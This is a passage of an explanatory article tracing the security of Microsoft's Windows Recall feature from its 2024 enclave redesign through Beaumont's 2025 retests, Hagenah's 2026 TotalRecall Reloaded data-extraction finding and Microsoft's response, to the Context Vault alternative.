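To search, the user opens Recall and Windows Hello checks their face or fingerprint. The enclave briefly decrypts the data, runs the search and passes the results to a background program, which Microsoft shields from other programs with the same technology it uses to protect antivirus software. The results then appear in the Recall window. After a while the permission expires and the user has to authenticate again. Recall also limits how many requests it will answer, so that malware can't flood it with queries.

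Microsoft wrote that the time limit restricts "attempts by latent malware trying to 'ride along' with a user authentication", meaning malware already on the PC that waits for the owner to unlock Recall. Microsoft had left this case open in June, and it now claimed only to restrict such attempts, not to prevent them. It added in the post that the Recall window runs outside the enclave and that the design treats the window as untrusted.

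### Which findings of 2024 the redesign answered

The encryption addressed Beaumont's main finding. An infostealer that copies the files now can't read them without the keys. Because the keys are tied to one user's Windows Hello identity, someone who opens the files from another account, even an administrator's, as Cunningham had done, shouldn't be able to read them either. The enclave should also prevent malware from altering the data, which Beaumont had reported was possible.

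Beaumont had also said he could turn Recall on remotely on a PC without the AI chip. Recall now checks that it is running on a Copilot+ PC with the required security hardware, and users must approve changes to its settings through Windows Hello.

Recall stays off unless the owner turns it on, as Microsoft had promised in June 2024, and the owner can now uninstall it. According to the reports that mjtsai collected, an uninstall option appeared in early September and Microsoft called it a bug. By the end of the month, the company had decided to let users uninstall Recall, including its AI models.

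Microsoft added a filter, on by default, to reduce how often Recall saved passwords, card numbers and national ID numbers. But Microsoft offered no protection for disappearing messages, which Recall would still keep.

Microsoft's offensive security team had spent months testing the design, and an outside company had done its own review and penetration test. Microsoft did not name the company or publish its findings in the post, so outsiders could not judge how thorough the testing had been.

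### Beaumont's retest in April 2025

By December 2024, Windows Insiders had Recall again. On 25 April 2025, Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025) announced that Recall was generally available, although the company still labelled it a preview. Microsoft rolled it out gradually over the following month and planned to bring it to the European Economic Area later in the year. Recall still ran only on Copilot+ PCs, which by Microsoft's figures made up 15 percent of premium-priced laptops in the US in the last quarter of 2024.

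Beaumont had published his new tests on DoublePulsar by the day of the release, so he must have used a preview version. Pixel Envy's *Microsoft Is Bringing Recall Back to Windows* quotes him explaining that he went back to Recall because there had been "zero published research" on it in almost a year and news articles had just reprinted Microsoft's assurances. This was a little unfair to Avram Piltch, who had tested the new filter for Tom's Hardware in December and found that it worked on two shopping sites but missed sensitive data elsewhere.

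Beaumont thought both the set-up process and the security had improved. To test whether someone close to him could get in, he asked his partner to use his PC while he was away from his desk and find out whom he had talked to on Signal the day before and what he had said. She guessed his PIN, according to Doffman (2025) in *Microsoft’s AI Starts Reading All Your WhatsApp, Signal Messages*. Beaumont wrote that within five minutes a non-technical person had access to everything he had done on the PC, including Signal conversations that had since disappeared.

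This was one person guessing one PIN, and a partner has a better chance than a stranger. Eva Galperin had warned about this kind of intruder in May 2024, when she brought up domestic abuse. Microsoft had described the PIN as a fallback to keep people from losing their data if a camera or fingerprint reader broke. On Beaumont's PC, however, either a fingerprint or the PIN opened Recall, so having to enrol a fingerprint first did not protect him from someone who knew or could guess the PIN.

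Landymore reports in *Microsoft’s AI Secretly Copying All Your Private Messages* that the PIN had four digits, which allows 10,000 combinations. Windows limits repeated attempts, so a thief can't try them all, but the limit helps much less against someone who starts with a likely guess, such as the owner's birthday.

Goodin (2025) reported in *“Microsoft has simply given us no other option,” Signal says* that Recall also kept saving Beaumont's payment card details despite the filter. Piltch tested the filter again later that year for The Register. PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers* said that the filter usually worked when the screen showed a telltale keyword, but did not catch everything. The woman reading her bank statement therefore couldn't rely on it to keep her card number out of Recall.

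In another test, Beaumont sent someone a self-deleting message with an unpublished photo of a famous friend. Recall saved the photo and, he wrote, "indexed the photo of the person by name". If the recipient had been running Recall too, their PC would have kept a copy that they could export later. Recall may have recognised the friend from public photos or picked up the name from text on the screen, so the test does not show that it could name an ordinary person from a photo.

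The most serious and least certain claim from this period is Pixel Envy's, that Beaumont "may have found the decryption key". This would contradict Microsoft's statement that only the enclave can use the keys. Doffman, Landymore and Goodin did not mention a key in their accounts of his tests, and Goodin wrote in May that it was still unclear whether malware could decrypt the data. Beaumont's 2025 tests are good evidence that someone with the PIN could read what Recall had saved, but they do not establish whether malware could do the same.

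Beaumont also found that developers still had no proper way to keep their apps out of Recall, and he advised people to ask whether the other person had Recall on before discussing anything sensitive. On 21 May 2025, Signal began marking its Windows app as copy-protected by default, which makes the app appear blank in Recall and other screenshots (jlund, 2025, *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*). The block can interfere with screen readers, and Goodin pointed out that it protects a conversation only if every participant using Signal on Windows leaves it on.

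### TotalRecall Reloaded

In April 2026, Hagenah answered the question about malware when he published a new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded. He found a weakness in the last step of a search, when decrypted screenshots and text reach the program that displays them. He had not broken the encryption, and he called the enclave "rock solid".

iTnews reported that this display program lacked the usual protections against interference from other programs. Microsoft had shielded the background program that handles the data just before it, but not the one that shows it to the user. Malware with the user's ordinary rights could therefore take over the display program's access and request Recall's data through it. It didn't need administrator rights or a flaw in Windows itself.

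The malware must wait until the user opens Recall and authenticates, but it can then take far more than the results of one search. Hagenah said that his tool "silently holds the door open behind you" and then extracts everything Recall has captured, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft’s Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026). If so, Microsoft's limits on time and on the number of requests did not stop him. When someone unlocks Recall to look for a recipe, malware could copy months of their bank statements and private messages.

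This is still harder for criminals than in 2024, when an infostealer could copy the database within seconds of starting. An infostealer that runs only briefly will get little this way unless the user has unlocked Recall. Malware that stays on the PC for days has a much better chance, but security software also has longer to find it. Hagenah thought the scale of the danger was limited, because Recall runs only on Copilot+ PCs and people have to turn it on. But he considered targeted surveillance "absolutely realistic".

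He also reported two problems that did not require unlocking Recall. According to iTnews, he could extract screenshots and read some of the information stored with them without Windows Hello, and he could use a standard user account to delete Recall data. iTnews did not report how many screenshots he could extract, but even a few would conflict with Microsoft's statement that snapshots are available only after the user authenticates. An intruder could also delete evidence that investigators might have found in Recall.

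### Microsoft's ruling

Hagenah reported the main attack to Microsoft's Security Response Center on 6 March 2026 and included his full source code. Microsoft opened a case nine days later. On 3 April it closed the case and told him that the behaviour was not "a bypass of a security boundary or unauthorized access to data".

Microsoft counts a flaw as a vulnerability only if it lets an attacker cross a security boundary, and Hagenah did not cross the one around the enclave. His tool ran as the signed-in user, after that user had given permission, and took data that the enclave had already released. Windows does not generally protect a user's programs from one another. Microsoft also said that the attack was consistent with Recall's "current, documented security design".

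Microsoft is right about the documentation, since its 2024 post did describe the Recall window as untrusted. But the same post gave people reason to expect some protection from malware that waits for a sign-in, which is how Hagenah's tool works. A user who opens Recall means to see her own history, not to share it with every program running under her account. Microsoft has only classified the problem, without making the data any safer.

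Hagenah replied in PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* that the vault is real but "the trust boundary ends too early". He told CSO Online that Microsoft could fairly easily add protections to the display program, which would block his particular technique. A lasting fix would take more work, because Microsoft would have to draw the Recall window inside a protected program or display the pictures without ever handing the raw data to an unprotected one.

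Windows already does something similar for copy-protected films, so the second approach is plausible. Malware might still record whatever the user was looking at, but it would get a handful of snapshots instead of the whole archive.

Hagenah published his source code so that makers of security software could learn to detect the attack before criminals worked it out. This was riskier than releasing the first TotalRecall, because people now owned PCs with Recall. But Microsoft had already closed the case, so he had little reason to expect a fix if he waited.

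### Beaumont's post of March 2026

Beaumont had returned to the subject on 11 March, five days after Hagenah's report to Microsoft and about a month before CSO Online covered it. "Yep, you can just read the database as a user process," he wrote on Mastodon. He added that the database tracked the user's activity in "all manner of fields" that Microsoft had not disclosed, and that no security software had raised an alert.

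This sounds broader than Hagenah's result. Taken literally, it means that any program running as the user can open the database at any time, without waiting for a sign-in. That would mean the encryption had failed, but Hagenah examined it closely and found that it had not. CSO Online reported that Beaumont had tested Recall separately and reached a similar conclusion, but it did not say how he got the data. He may have read it while Recall was unlocked, as Hagenah did. Or he may have seen the information that Hagenah could read without Windows Hello, which could explain the undisclosed fields.

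Together, the post and Hagenah's tool support the claim that an ordinary program could still access Recall data in 2026, at least in some circumstances. The post is too short to show that the redesign had made no difference.

In 2024, Microsoft Defender recognised Beaumont's infostealer but acted too late. That was an off-the-shelf program, which security companies had probably seen before. If he wrote his own program in 2026, it would have been new to security software, which could have caught it only by detecting that it was reading Recall data. The missing alerts suggest that this did not happen. But Beaumont didn't name the products or describe their settings, so his test is weak evidence about security software in general.

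### Recall in late 2026

Microsoft has since been testing a different kind of memory app, Context Vault, which saves what the user adds to it and does not record the screen. TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* described it as a reined-in alternative to Recall. The Japanese software site SoftAntenna, citing the news site Windows Latest, gave the app's code name as Project Pantheon.

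This would address an objection that encryption could not. A disappearing message would enter Context Vault only if the recipient chose to save it, and a bank statement that someone glanced at and closed would leave no copy. Malware would have less to steal, but people would presumably save what mattered most to them, so Microsoft would still need to protect the data well.

A German article, *Windows 11* (2026), reported in November that Microsoft was apparently planning to release Recall more widely after making some changes. The report is unconfirmed, and its headline, about a new Recall function, could equally refer to Context Vault. If the plan is real, the security risk will depend largely on whether the changes include the display program. Hagenah had cited Recall's restriction to Copilot+ PCs as one reason few people were exposed, so a wider release could expose more.
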